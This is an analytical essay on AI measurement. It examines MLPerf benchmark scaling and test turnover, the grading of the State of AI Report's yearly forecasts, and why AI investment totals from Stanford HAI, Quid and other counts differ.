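CoreWeave calls its scaling "near-linear", which is fair for the first doubling but generous for the second. The 8,192-GPU result is 69% efficient measured from 2,048 GPUs and 52% efficient measured from 256, so the fastest run used almost twice as many GPU-minutes as the smallest to do the same job. An efficiency figure is hard to interpret without its starting point, because a company can get a higher one by starting from a larger system.

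The first two CoreWeave times also give a rough forecast of the third. The forecast assumes that every run has a fixed part, which more GPUs cannot shorten, and a part that halves with each doubling of the GPU count. The times of 5.54 and 3.09 minutes then imply a fixed part of 0.64 minutes and a total of 1.87 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. The actual time was 8% longer, so some of the overhead grew with the system. Likely reasons are communication between chips and the larger batches that big systems need.

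The next round shows how to separate a new chip from new software. In version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reports "2x" the performance of the GB300 for its new Vera Rubin system, with 1,024 GPUs each. The AI-written summary on the same page gives times of 4.14 and 8.03 minutes, a ratio of 1.94. Version 6.0 had no GB300 result at 1,024 GPUs in Wccftech's chart, but a point midway between 512 and 2,048 GPUs on a logarithmic scale gives

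√(17.52 × 5.54) ≈ 9.85 minutes

The GB300 seems to have become about 1.2 times as fast in five months (9.85 ÷ 8.03), and the new chip adds a factor of 1.94, for a combined speedup of 2.4. The 1.2 is only a rough estimate because it assumes that the test stayed the same and that scaling was smooth between the two sizes.

NVIDIA also reports efficiency above 97% for Vera Rubin between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. The GB300 lost most of its efficiency at sizes above that range, so it is too early to say that the new system scales better to many thousands of GPUs. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in version 6.1 still came from 10,240 GB300s.

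DeepSeek-V3 was also the test on which Vera Rubin gained the most. On the other six, the gain per GPU was between 1.4 and 1.6 times, and the median of all seven is 1.5. A trend line through the "up to" figures of successive generations would connect each generation's best result, and those results may come from different tests.

### When the tests change

Measuring a trend requires the same test at the start and end, but MLPerf often replaces its tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the last round for each older test. Six of the seven tests from 2018 have ended, and the seventh, the recommendation model NCF, is missing from the list.

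| Test from 2018 | First target | Last listed target | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, translation | 21.8 BLEU | 24.0 BLEU | 0.7 |
| Transformer, translation | 25.0 BLEU | 25.0 BLEU | 0.7 |
| SSD, object detection | 21.2 mAP | 23.0 mAP | 1.1 |
| MiniGo | 40% of professional moves | 50% wins against a saved model | 2.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, detection and outlining | 37.7 and 33.9 | 37.7 and 33.9 | 3.1 |
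| ResNet-50, image classification | 74.9% | 75.9% | 4.1 |

A raised target makes progress look slower than it was, because the later systems had to do more work. If a test takes 10 minutes in two consecutive rounds but the second round's target needs 15% more epochs, the hardware and software have improved by about 15% even though the times are the same. MiniGo's change is a bigger problem for a trend, because its old and new targets measure different things and no correction factor connects them.

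Of the benchmarks in the original suite, only ResNet-50 and Mask R-CNN appear in every version from 0.7 to 3.1, which cover 2020 to 2023. ResNet-50 is the better choice because it is the simpler test, and its 75.9% accuracy target dates from version 0.6. Progress can be measured by taking one maker's closed-division results on a fixed number of accelerators, such as the eight in a common server, and dividing each training time by the next. The fastest times belong in a separate series, with the number of chips listed beside each one. Moore's law gives a factor of about 3.1 for the 39 months between the results of version 0.7 in July 2020 and version 3.1 in November 2023. The gain on eight accelerators can be compared with that factor, as long as gains from software and extra power are not attributed to better chips.

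More recent series are even shorter. Of the seven training tests in version 5.1, only Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 70B LoRA and FLUX.1 remained in version 6.1 a year later. The new tests in 2026 include DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, two language models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts. The recommendation test has used at least four models (NCF, DLRM, DLRM-DCNv2 and now DLRMv4), so a chart line labelled "recommendation" could join results from four different tests. Five of the eleven inference tests in version 6.0 were new or updated, and taekim quotes a working group chair who calls this the suite's most significant revision so far.

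One can link an old test to its replacement if the same system ran both in the same round, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. The result still depends on which tests the suite includes. If a chip gains 1.4 times on recommendation and 2 times on DeepSeek-V3, its overall gain will look larger when a suite replaces a test like the first with one like the second.

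### Who entered and who stayed away

Voluntary entry affects trends as well as rankings. Suppose a maker's chip runs at 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6 times the speed of its main rival on four tests, an average of 0.95. If the maker publishes only the first two results, the published average is 1.2. If it publishes all four in the next round with the same chip, the average falls by about a fifth, although the chip is no slower.

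Some makers have innocent reasons to skip a test. Mattson and colleagues mention that some models fail to train with the very large batches that big systems need.

AMD shows how large the gaps can be. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that AMD first entered the training contest in version 5.0, in 2025, although other companies had earlier entered computers with AMD GPUs. The training results from 2020 to 2023 therefore include no entries from AMD itself. AMD then reported a gain of 3.5 times on Llama 2 70B between versions 5.0 and 6.0. Over that year it moved from the MI300X to the MI355X, switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and improved its software, so the gain combines the effects of all three changes.

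In Inference version 6.0, published on 1 April 2026, AMD had no result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced reasoning model in the suite. An AMD representative told taekim that the company intended to submit one in future, and it did so in the next round. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios. NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's win is partly due to cluster size. With 72 GPUs, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. Intel entered a graphics chip and the only stand-alone processor in the round.

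Google has entered its own chips irregularly. It submitted its Trillium TPU to Inference version 5.0, with results in April 2025, and then no TPU in versions 5.1 and 6.0. Its training entries changed just as much:

- In version 5.0, Trillium appeared on the image-generation test only.
- In version 6.0, Google entered DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA GPUs.
- In version 6.1, it entered both NVIDIA GPUs and its newer Ironwood TPUs.

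A line through Google's training results would therefore switch chip makers halfway.

A chip's absence from MLPerf shows little about its speed. While Google's Ironwood was absent from MLPerf Inference, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested it on its own benchmark, InferenceX. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than two of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on the language model Qwen 3.5 397B. Even if that is a best case, Google had no need to hide a chip that performs this well.

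NVIDIA was the only platform with results on every test in Training versions 6.0 and 6.1 and Inference version 6.0. Its results are therefore the most useful for a trend, but that trend is about NVIDIA, not AI hardware in general. MLCommons (2026) announced record diversity in Training version 6.0, with 95 systems and 13 types of accelerator from 24 organisations. Going by NVIDIA's list of partners and the entrants' own statements, 20 of the 24 used NVIDIA chips and the other four used AMD's, so the diversity was mostly in servers and clouds.

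News reports are an unreliable source for who did not submit results. Wccftech lists "no submission" on the GPT-OSS 20B test for every chipmaker except NVIDIA, but the cloud company Vultr says it entered that test in the same round with AMD GPUs.

### The case against MLPerf, and the organisers' defence

The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) criticises Inference version 6.0 because the results are only partly comparable. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each claimed top spots using different system sizes, models and arrival patterns. In that round NVIDIA lists about 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of words, per second for DeepSeek-R1 offline and about 250,000 in a pattern meant for interactive use. One company's advertised offline speed could therefore be about ten times another's interactive speed even if their chips were equally fast.

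Pavan Yalamanchili, a co-chair of the MLPerf training group, points out that the rules require every entry to reach an accuracy threshold, so the results show which ways of using 4-bit numbers work. In response to the worry that only rich companies can take part, his co-chair Shriya Rishab says the GPT-OSS 20B test uses a short but representative piece of training and fits on a single server with eight GPUs.

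Both points are good, but they apply only to submitted results. MLPerf cannot make a company enter, and each entrant chooses its own system size and pattern. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest against rankings and headlines, and weaker against careful comparisons of the same test, pattern and number of chips. For example, CoreWeave writes that its Llama 3.1 405B result was 2.8 times as fast as in version 5.0 and that the gain did not come from more GPUs. Its post gives the size of only the new system, 4,096 GPUs, so the claim needs checking against the version 5.0 entry.

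MLCommons published the first results for MLPerf Endpoints, which covers AI agents among other uses, on the same day as those for Training version 6.1. Koparkar reports a generational gain of more than ten times in work per watt for NVIDIA. Because Endpoints had no earlier round, this compares two generations of hardware rather than results from two dates. A trend can begin only with the next round, and only if the tests stay the same.

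## Writing a yearly review and grading its forecasts: the State of AI Report

Papers with Code and MLPerf could only cover work that somebody had turned into a test. The State of AI Report also covers drug trials, export controls and the job market for researchers. Its contents are an editorial choice made each year, which nobody can rerun like a benchmark. But readers can compare an old edition with what happened next. To make this easier, each edition ends with forecasts, which are graded a year later.

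### How the authors put an edition together

The 2020 edition, by Benaich and Hogarth, has 177 slides, most with a claim as the headline and a chart or a few lines of text to support it. Its sections cover research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. In 2022, a section on AI safety replaced the one on talent. Benaich (2026) writes in *State of AI Report 2026* that much of the work is deciding what deserves attention, checking what the evidence supports and debating it with researchers and builders.

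The authors also invite people to review the slides. They thanked nine reviewers in 2020, including Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, and 14 in 2021, including Sebastian Ruder of NLP-progress. These reviewers know the field well, though some worked for companies that the slides discuss. The authors choose their own reviewers, whereas an MLPerf entry must pass review by a committee of rivals.

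A temporary assistant does some of the checking. State of AI Report's *Full Reference for LLMs* includes the job advertisement for 2026, which offered up to $3,000 for about 30 days of work between July and September. The duties were research, charts, slides, fact-checking and coordinating the peer review. Hogarth left in 2023 to lead the UK government's AI safety taskforce, and Benaich has since produced the report with the team at his firm, Air Street Capital.

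### Claims from 2020 to 2023, and what followed

In 2020, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that huge models, large companies and massive training costs dominated language AI, and this remained true. They were too pessimistic about image recognition. They warned that, without major breakthroughs, cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 1% would cost over a hundred billion billion dollars. A year later, they reported a record accuracy of 90.88%, an error rate of 9.1%. The cost estimate was extrapolated from existing methods, but the gain came from models that borrowed parts of the Transformer.

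The same edition said that biology was having its "AI moment" and pointed to the first trial of an AI-discovered drug, in Japan. AI-discovered drugs have progressed since then, but slowly. Of the drugs from AI-first companies that Benaich listed in 2026, the two most advanced were in Phase 3, usually the last stage of trials before approval.

*State of AI Report 2021* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2021) estimated that fewer than 50 researchers worked full-time on AI safety at the major labs. It counted only selected organisations and people working on long-term alignment, the problem of making very capable AI behave as intended. *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) put the new number at 300 and the previous year's at under 100. The field had therefore grown at least sixfold from the first 2021 estimate, or at least threefold from the second. According to Air Street Press,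 the publication of Benaich's own firm, the headcounts upset a few tech companies, but none of them would supply a better number.

Another theme of the 2021 edition was JAX, Google's programming framework for AI research. The report forecast that JAX's share of new code repositories on Papers with Code would rise from 1% to 5% within a year, but it stayed below 1%. Air Street Press later pointed out that xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini both use JAX. Public code gave little sign of the framework's importance at a few big labs.

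In the 2022 edition, published seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that community groups were releasing large models at breakneck speed and could compete with the big labs. A year later, Benaich saw a "capabilities chasm" between GPT-4 and the best open alternative, and he told TIME (2023) that there had been a significant snap back towards big technology companies. The gap then narrowed again, with the open model DeepSeek-R1 beating OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests within three months of the 2024 edition. The 2022 claim that academia did almost none of the large-scale work has held up better. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

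In October 2023, Benaich was right to call GPT-4 the most capable model, but *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) described leading models as converging. He had also repeated an estimate that language models would exhaust the supply of human-written data by 2025. They kept improving after that, partly because developers let them compute for longer before answering. Some of the news went out of date even sooner. Within a fortnight of the 2023 edition, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence to operate after a serious accident. Claims about who was ahead tended to last about a year, so anyone quoting them should give the edition's date.

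### Counting the chips that papers name

The 2022 edition introduced a count of research papers by the chips their authors used. Zeta Alpha, which runs a search engine for AI research, supplies the data. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) defines the figure as the number of open-source AI papers that cite using specific chips. The table combines the figures Benaich's team and Zeta Alpha published in late 2022 with the final numbers for 2023 from Air Street Press (2024) and for 2024 from Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*.

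| Year | NVIDIA | Google's TPUs | AI chip startups | NVIDIA papers per TPU paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 21,000 | 257 | 172 (five companies) | about 80 |
| 2023 | over 29,000 | 167 | 243 (five companies) | about 170 |
| 2024 | 44,389 | 1,702 | 586 (six companies) | 26 |

The State of AI Report summarized the first count as NVIDIA being 20 to 100 times ahead. That fairly describes the 2022 row, and NVIDIA clearly dominates in every year. The smaller numbers are much less reliable. The number of papers naming TPUs fell by a third in 2023 and then rose tenfold in 2024. Google's real use of its chips is unlikely to have changed that much, so Zeta Alpha may have changed its searches or the set of papers it covered.

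The 91% in the title is NVIDIA's share of chip mentions, so it leaves out papers that name no chip. Air Street Press also reported that 160 papers in 2023, or 0.55% of all AI papers, used the H100, NVIDIA's best chip at the time. But 160 is 0.55% of the roughly 29,000 papers that named an NVIDIA chip, so the share of all AI papers must have been lower.

Air Street Press calls the count a leading indicator of industry usage, because researchers adopt new chips early. The H100 is a poor example, since only 160 papers from 2023 named it while Meta was planning to own about 350,000 by the end of 2024. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 9,823 papers for the H100 and its successor, the H200, in 2026, after newer chips had gone on sale. Graphcore was the most cited startup in 2022 but did not prosper, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Most papers on startups'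 chips had authors from the startup itself.

The largest labs are the biggest gap in the count. They publish less of their best work than they used to, and researchers who rent a model over the internet often don't know or mention which chip runs it. By October 2026, OpenAI had contracted about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from NVIDIA and about 19 from other suppliers. Many of these contracts are upper limits, but NVIDIA's share of them is far below its 91% share in the papers. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) accept in *State of AI Report 2022* that the count does not measure chips shipped, revenue or use inside private data centres. It does show which hardware and software other researchers are likely to need to repeat published work.

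Figures for the current year are projections. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* forecast that the number of papers naming NVIDIA chips would fall by 13% in 2025. The 2026 update implies a final count of about 40,300, a fall of 9%.

### The forecasts and their grades

The State of AI Report (2026) publishes its grading rules. Each forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline so that it can be checked about a year later. The report then grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as predicting the right event but the wrong size. The report promises never to edit a forecast's original wording or quietly change a verdict.

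By the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 forecasts:

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
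| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The strict hit rate counts only full hits, and the other rate gives each partial half a point:

strict = 33 ÷ 69 = 48%

with half credit = (33 + 0.5 × 13) ÷ 69 = 39.5 ÷ 69 = 57%

Of the 35 forecasts in the 2020 to 2023 editions, 19 were hits, 4 were partial hits and 12 were misses. The strict rate, which counts only full hits, is 19 ÷ 35 = 54%. Counting each partial as half a hit gives 21 ÷ 35 = 60%. The sample is too small for fine comparisons. If the outcomes were independent, the 95% interval for the strict rate would run from 38% to 70%.

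The State of AI Report scored highest on industry, at 75%, and lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, counting its forecasts up to 2024 and giving half credit for partial hits. It made only four forecasts on each of the last two topics, so one more hit would have raised either score to 63%.

### The Arm deal and the billion-dollar model

In the autumn of 2020, NVIDIA wanted to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs are in most phones. The 2020 edition listed earlier cross-border takeover attempts in the chip industry. Governments had blocked five of the six whose outcome was known. Hermann Hauser, who helped found Arm, argued that the sale would cost jobs in the UK, end Arm's neutrality among its customers and let the US government decide who could use its designs. Benaich and Hogarth forecast that NVIDIA would not complete the purchase.

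A year later they graded this forecast a hit because the deal had missed its deadline and was under investigation. That was premature, since regulators could still have approved it. NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges, as State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) recounts. The forecast was right, and the slides had given good reasons for it.

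The billion-dollar forecast is harder to judge. The 2020 edition put the likely budget for training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $10 million. In October 2023, Benaich forecast that some group would spend more than $1 billion, about a hundred times as much, on training a single model within a year. The 2024 edition graded the forecast a miss, commenting that it needed another year. The State of AI Report now says that events have overtaken the forecast, but names no model.

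Outsiders would have trouble settling the matter, because the largest labs no longer disclose how they train their models. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had completed a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The forecast also doesn't define what counts as spending. Suppose a lab spends $400 million on computing for the final run, $350 million on earlier experiments, and $300 million on staff and data. The total is $1.05 billion if all of these count, but $400 million if only the final run does.

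### How generous the grades were

The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat partial hits with suspicion, but some of its full hits deserve more suspicion than the partial ones. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every forecast with the reason for its grade, and for at least five from the 2020 to 2023 editions, the reason does not support a full hit.

| Edition | Forecast | Evidence for the hit | What was missing |
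|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A small hybrid model matches the ImageNet record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters | Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% | Lower score, and about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2021 | Agents that use transformer world models beat people in large, rich games | Two models made "progress in this direction" | Any such win |
| 2022 | Developers train a leading language model on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla | GPT-4 reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion | 9.3 times, from an unconfirmed report |
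| 2023 | An AI-generated song reaches the US Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024 | An earlier song, and one that reached number 27 in Germany | A song that did so after the forecast |
| 2023 | A large AI company acquires a maker of chips for inference | OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money, and cloud companies were designing chips | An acquisition |

The last forecast also breaks the rule about wording. According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened the forecast to "acquires or builds", and the scorecard now prints the broader version as the forecast. Under the authors' own definition, all five should be partials at most. Regrading them as partials would leave 14 hits, 9 partials and 12 misses. The strict hit rate would fall from 54% to 40%, and the rate with half credit for partials would fall from 60% to 53%.

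The report has been stricter with forecasts that came true late. In 2022 it revisited six old ones and found, for example, that a European defence startup had since raised $100 million. Counting these late successes would add four hits to the total of 33, but the official record still has them as misses. This supports the report's view that its forecasts are more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2021 it forecast that Anthropic would publish work good enough to make it a third pole of research into human-level AI. The report graded this a miss in 2022, but by 2026 Benaich described a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The evidence is limited, because many forecasts come true eventually without a deadline, and the report chose which old ones to revisit.

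### What the hit rate leaves out

Even with perfect grading, a hit rate of 54% would be hard to interpret, because it would be impressive if most of the forecasts were long shots but poor if most were near certainties. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts are about events that seldom happen in a given year. According to the report, predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

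The reply is reasonable but comes without any estimate of the base rates, and some of the forecasts were of exactly the kind it dismisses. Five predicted that things would stay as they were:

- deep learning would keep dominating the discussion (2018)
- no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in a year (2019)
- NVIDIA would fail to complete its purchase of Arm (2020)
- global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments (2023)
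- rivals would make no real dent in NVIDIA's market position (2024)

Four were hits and one was a partial. The strict rate for the other 64 is 29 ÷ 64 = 45%.

When the 2025 edition appeared, a reviewer in *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) thought that most of its forecasts seemed obvious, but only two of the ten came fully true. Several required two events, which makes a forecast much less likely to come true than it sounds. One required a large retailer to make more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents and advertising spending on agents to reach $5 billion. If the two events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the forecast would have only a 25% chance of coming true. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) defends requiring every part, since otherwise the grade would test only a loose version of the claim. He is right, but two separate forecasts would have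 been easier to score.

To measure skill, the authors would have to publish a probability with each forecast. They could then use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who believes an event has probability q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest at p = q, and exaggerating or hedging makes it worse.

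The 2023 edition, in which five of the ten forecasts came fully true, shows why the comparison matters. Suppose Benaich had given each forecast a 60% chance. His Brier score would have been (5 × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.26. If past experience had suggested 20% for such events, always saying 20% would have scored (5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.34, and Benaich would have shown some skill. But if experience had suggested 50%, always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than his score. A forecaster who could also tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, and gave 80% to the five that happened and 30% to the others, would have scored 0.065.

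The scorecard would also need to give each forecast a clear yes-or-no condition, a source that settles it and a date, because a Brier score in this form doesn't allow partial grades. The 2025 forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections got a partial grade because the authors graded it before the elections. One of the nine open forecasts from 2026 consists only of the words "AGI 2027", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Nobody could grade that forecast without first agreeing on a test.

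The comparison forecasts may be easier to get. The website lets readers vote on open forecasts, so the State of AI Report could save the average vote from the first weeks and later compare it with its own probabilities. The voters would mostly be fans of the report, but they would at least record their expectations before the outcome was known.

When a forecast concerns a quantity, measuring the size of its error is more informative than marking it right or wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Some forecasters expected the best score to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but it ended nearer 80%. A scorecard of hits and misses would show that they were wrong, but not that they were off by about ten points.

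## Counting investment, and why the totals differ

Totals for AI investment can differ without any of them being wrong, because they count different things. In October 2023 Benaich reported that generative AI companies had raised over $18 billion. Six months later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave three totals for 2023: $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI, $96.0 billion of private investment in all AI, and $189.2 billion of corporate investment of every kind.

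### From company deals to a headline total

The AI Index gets its investment data from Quid, a data analysis company formerly known as NetBase Quid. Quid takes company and deal records from Capital IQ, a database owned by S&P Global, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase. To identify AI companies, it searches business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). If more than 7,000 companies match, its software keeps the 7,000 most relevant. For the 2022 edition, 7,500 matched.

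This search classifies companies, not deals, so all of a company's funding counts even if AI is a small part of its business. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, as the largest private AI investment of 2022. The search also misses companies that build AI but describe it in other words.

Quid counts four types of deal:

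- **Private investment:** a company sells new shares or debt to selected investors. This includes venture capital.
- **Mergers and acquisitions:** a buyer takes more than 50% of the existing ownership.
- **Minority stakes:** a buyer takes less than 50% of the existing ownership.
- **Public offerings:** a company sells shares on a stock exchange.

In 2023, private investment came to $96.0 billion, mergers and acquisitions to $80.6 billion, and the other two types together to $12.6 billion. A company can only spend money that it receives itself, and when Microsoft bought the speech recognition company Nuance for $19.8 billion, the money went to Nuance's shareholders. Acquisitions show what buyers think AI companies are worth, but they are a poor guide to spending on AI development.

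The AI Index's startup figures include only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million in about the last ten years. The minimum applies to a company's total funding, so a first round of $300,000 counts if the company later raises enough. Deals with undisclosed amounts, which made up 680 of the 3,639 private deals in 2023 (almost a fifth), add nothing to the total. If they averaged $5 million, they would add $3.4 billion, or about 3.5%. Stanford HAI's average deal size of $32.4 million matches its data only if those 680 deals are left out ($95.99 billion ÷ 2,959), although it describes the average as total investment divided by all deals.

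The method notes don't specify whether a deal counts when the companies announce it or when they complete it. Microsoft announced the Nuance purchase in April 2021 and completed it in March 2022. The 2022 edition counted both this deal and the $8.0 billion purchase of the antivirus company Avast under 2021, but the 2023 edition lists them among the largest acquisitions of 2022. Quid may use the announcement date until a deal closes and the completion date afterwards. If so, the newest year in each edition would include some deals that later move to the next year, or disappear because the purchase collapses, as NVIDIA's purchase of Arm did.

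The notes also give no rule for converting currencies. A round of one billion yuan was worth about $157 million at the exchange rate of late 2021 and $145 million a year later. The 2023 edition also lists $2.15 billion for Idience, a South Korean drug developer, and $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone startup. These look like mistakes in currency or units, and the chapter's highlights omit both companies from the three largest private deals of 2022. The world total probably includes them, because the edition counts six private deals above $1 billion that year, and its lists of large deals reach six only with these two. Together they make up 4% of the world total, and Uali accounts for nearly all of Argentina's $1.52 billion.

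The AI Index does not adjust its totals for inflation. Our World in Data did so when it republished the 2023 edition's series for 2013 to 2022, with all four types of deal, as *Corporate investment in artificial intelligence by type*. US consumer prices rose by about 26% over those years, so Stanford HAI's reported thirteenfold growth was about tenfold in real terms.

### The year 2023 in several sources

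The last two rows of this table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives newer figures for the same year.

| Source | What it counted for 2023 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, 2023 edition | Money raised by generative AI companies, up to October | over 18 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Private investment in generative AI | 25.2 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Private investment in all AI | 96.0 |
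| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | All four types of deal | 189.2 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Private investment in all AI | 104.3 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | All four types of deal | 201.0 |

Benaich's report came out on 12 October, so it could not cover the last eleven weeks of the year. At a constant pace, its $18 billion would have reached about $23 billion by the end of December (18 × 365 ÷ 285). But investment was uneven. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, from January, among the largest in Stanford HAI's count. If Benaich counted it too, only the remaining $8 billion should be scaled up, which gives a full-year total of about $20 billion. The shorter period explains roughly $2 billion to $5 billion of the $7 billion gap.

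The rest is hard to attribute. Benaich does not name a database, minimum size or definition of a generative AI company in his summary of the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI used a separate search for "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence", so a company could qualify by using one of these terms on its website. The totals could also differ in how they treat large commitments. Microsoft described its OpenAI investment as lasting several years, so a count that puts all $10 billion in 2023 would be higher for that year than one that includes only the money paid by then.

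In the table, private investment rises from $25.2 billion to $96.0 billion because more companies qualify. Adding acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings brings the total to $189.2 billion. The increase to $201.0 billion comes from a later edition that uses the same categories for the same year.

### How the total for 2021 doubled

The figures for 2021 changed much more. The table shows them in four editions of the AI Index, in billions of dollars.

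| Edition | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions | Minority stakes and public offerings | Total for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93.5 | 72.0 | 10.9 | 176.5 |
| 2023 | 125.4 | 119.7 | 31.1 | 276.1 |
| 2024 | 132.4 | 173.4 | 31.6 | 337.4 |
| 2026 | 145.4 | 175.4 | 40.0 | 360.7 |

The total rose by 56% between the 2022 and 2023 editions and had doubled by 2026. Stanford HAI explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which grew from over 6 million company profiles to over 8 million between the two editions. The count of private AI deals for 2021 rose from 2,959 to 4,020, and the count of newly funded AI companies rose from 746 to 1,669.

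The search itself probably added more. A company that first mentioned AI on its website in 2023, or that had since passed the $1.5 million minimum, would bring its 2021 deals into the next count. The notes don't show how much each cause contributed. Some deals also left the 2021 total. If Nuance and Avast moved to 2022, the 2023 edition must have added about $75 billion of other acquisitions to 2021, because that column grew by $48 billion even without those two.

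Combining figures from different editions can create a false trend. Recording each year's total when it was first published gives a different series from taking all three years from the 2024 edition.

| Year | Total when first published | Total in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 176.5 | 337.4 |
| 2022 | 189.6 | 235.0 |
| 2023 | 189.2 | 189.2 |

The second column shows a fall of 44% in two years, whereas the first suggests that investment rose slightly and then levelled off. The first column also counts Nuance and Avast twice, because each edition put them in a different year. Percentage changes within one edition are much more stable than the totals. The fall from 2021 to 2022 was 30% or 31% in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions, even though the totals rose from edition to edition. The most consistent series takes every year from the newest edition, though its last figure will probably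 rise in later ones.

Even within a single edition, totals from distant years may not be comparable. The totals for 2013 to 2018 are identical in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions, to the nearest ten million dollars. If Quid had searched its growing database again for those years, some should have changed. The early totals therefore seem to come from an older, narrower search than the recent ones. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 edition that investment has grown about fortyfold since 2013, which may be too high for this reason.

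### The latest figures

For 2025, the AI Index counts $581.7 billion of corporate investment. Of this, $344.7 billion was private investment, more than double the 2024 figure, and generative AI companies received $170.9 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 12% of private investment.

Other counts for 2025 are much lower. S&P Global (2026) puts funding for AI companies at over $200 billion, and *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* reports $211 billion, a figure from Crunchbase and the conference organiser HumanX. S&P Global and Crunchbase own the two databases that Quid uses, and both databases should contain the largest rounds, so the gap of more than $130 billion more likely comes from different counting rules than from missing records. The Crunchbase total is about half of all venture capital, while Quid also counts private equity and debt, and its keyword search may include more companies.

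The totals for 2026 depend on even fewer deals. Generative AI companies raised a record $217.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI raised $120 billion of this in the first quarter and Anthropic $65 billion in the second, together 85% of the total. In August, PitchBook's *AI Quarterly* had the headline "$407 Billion Raised as Megadeals Dominate". The headline doesn't give the period or the types of company covered, so it isn't enough to compare this figure with S&P Global's.

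A single acquisition could have an even larger effect on the next AI Index. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, for $250 billion, more than the $214.4 billion that Quid counted for all AI acquisitions in 2025. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so the deal mostly moved ownership from one group of shareholders to another.

### Spending that deal counts miss

Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025), which republished the AI Index's generative AI series, warns that its source doesn't fully disclose its method. It says the figures may leave out some spending, including companies' internal research, government money and data centres.

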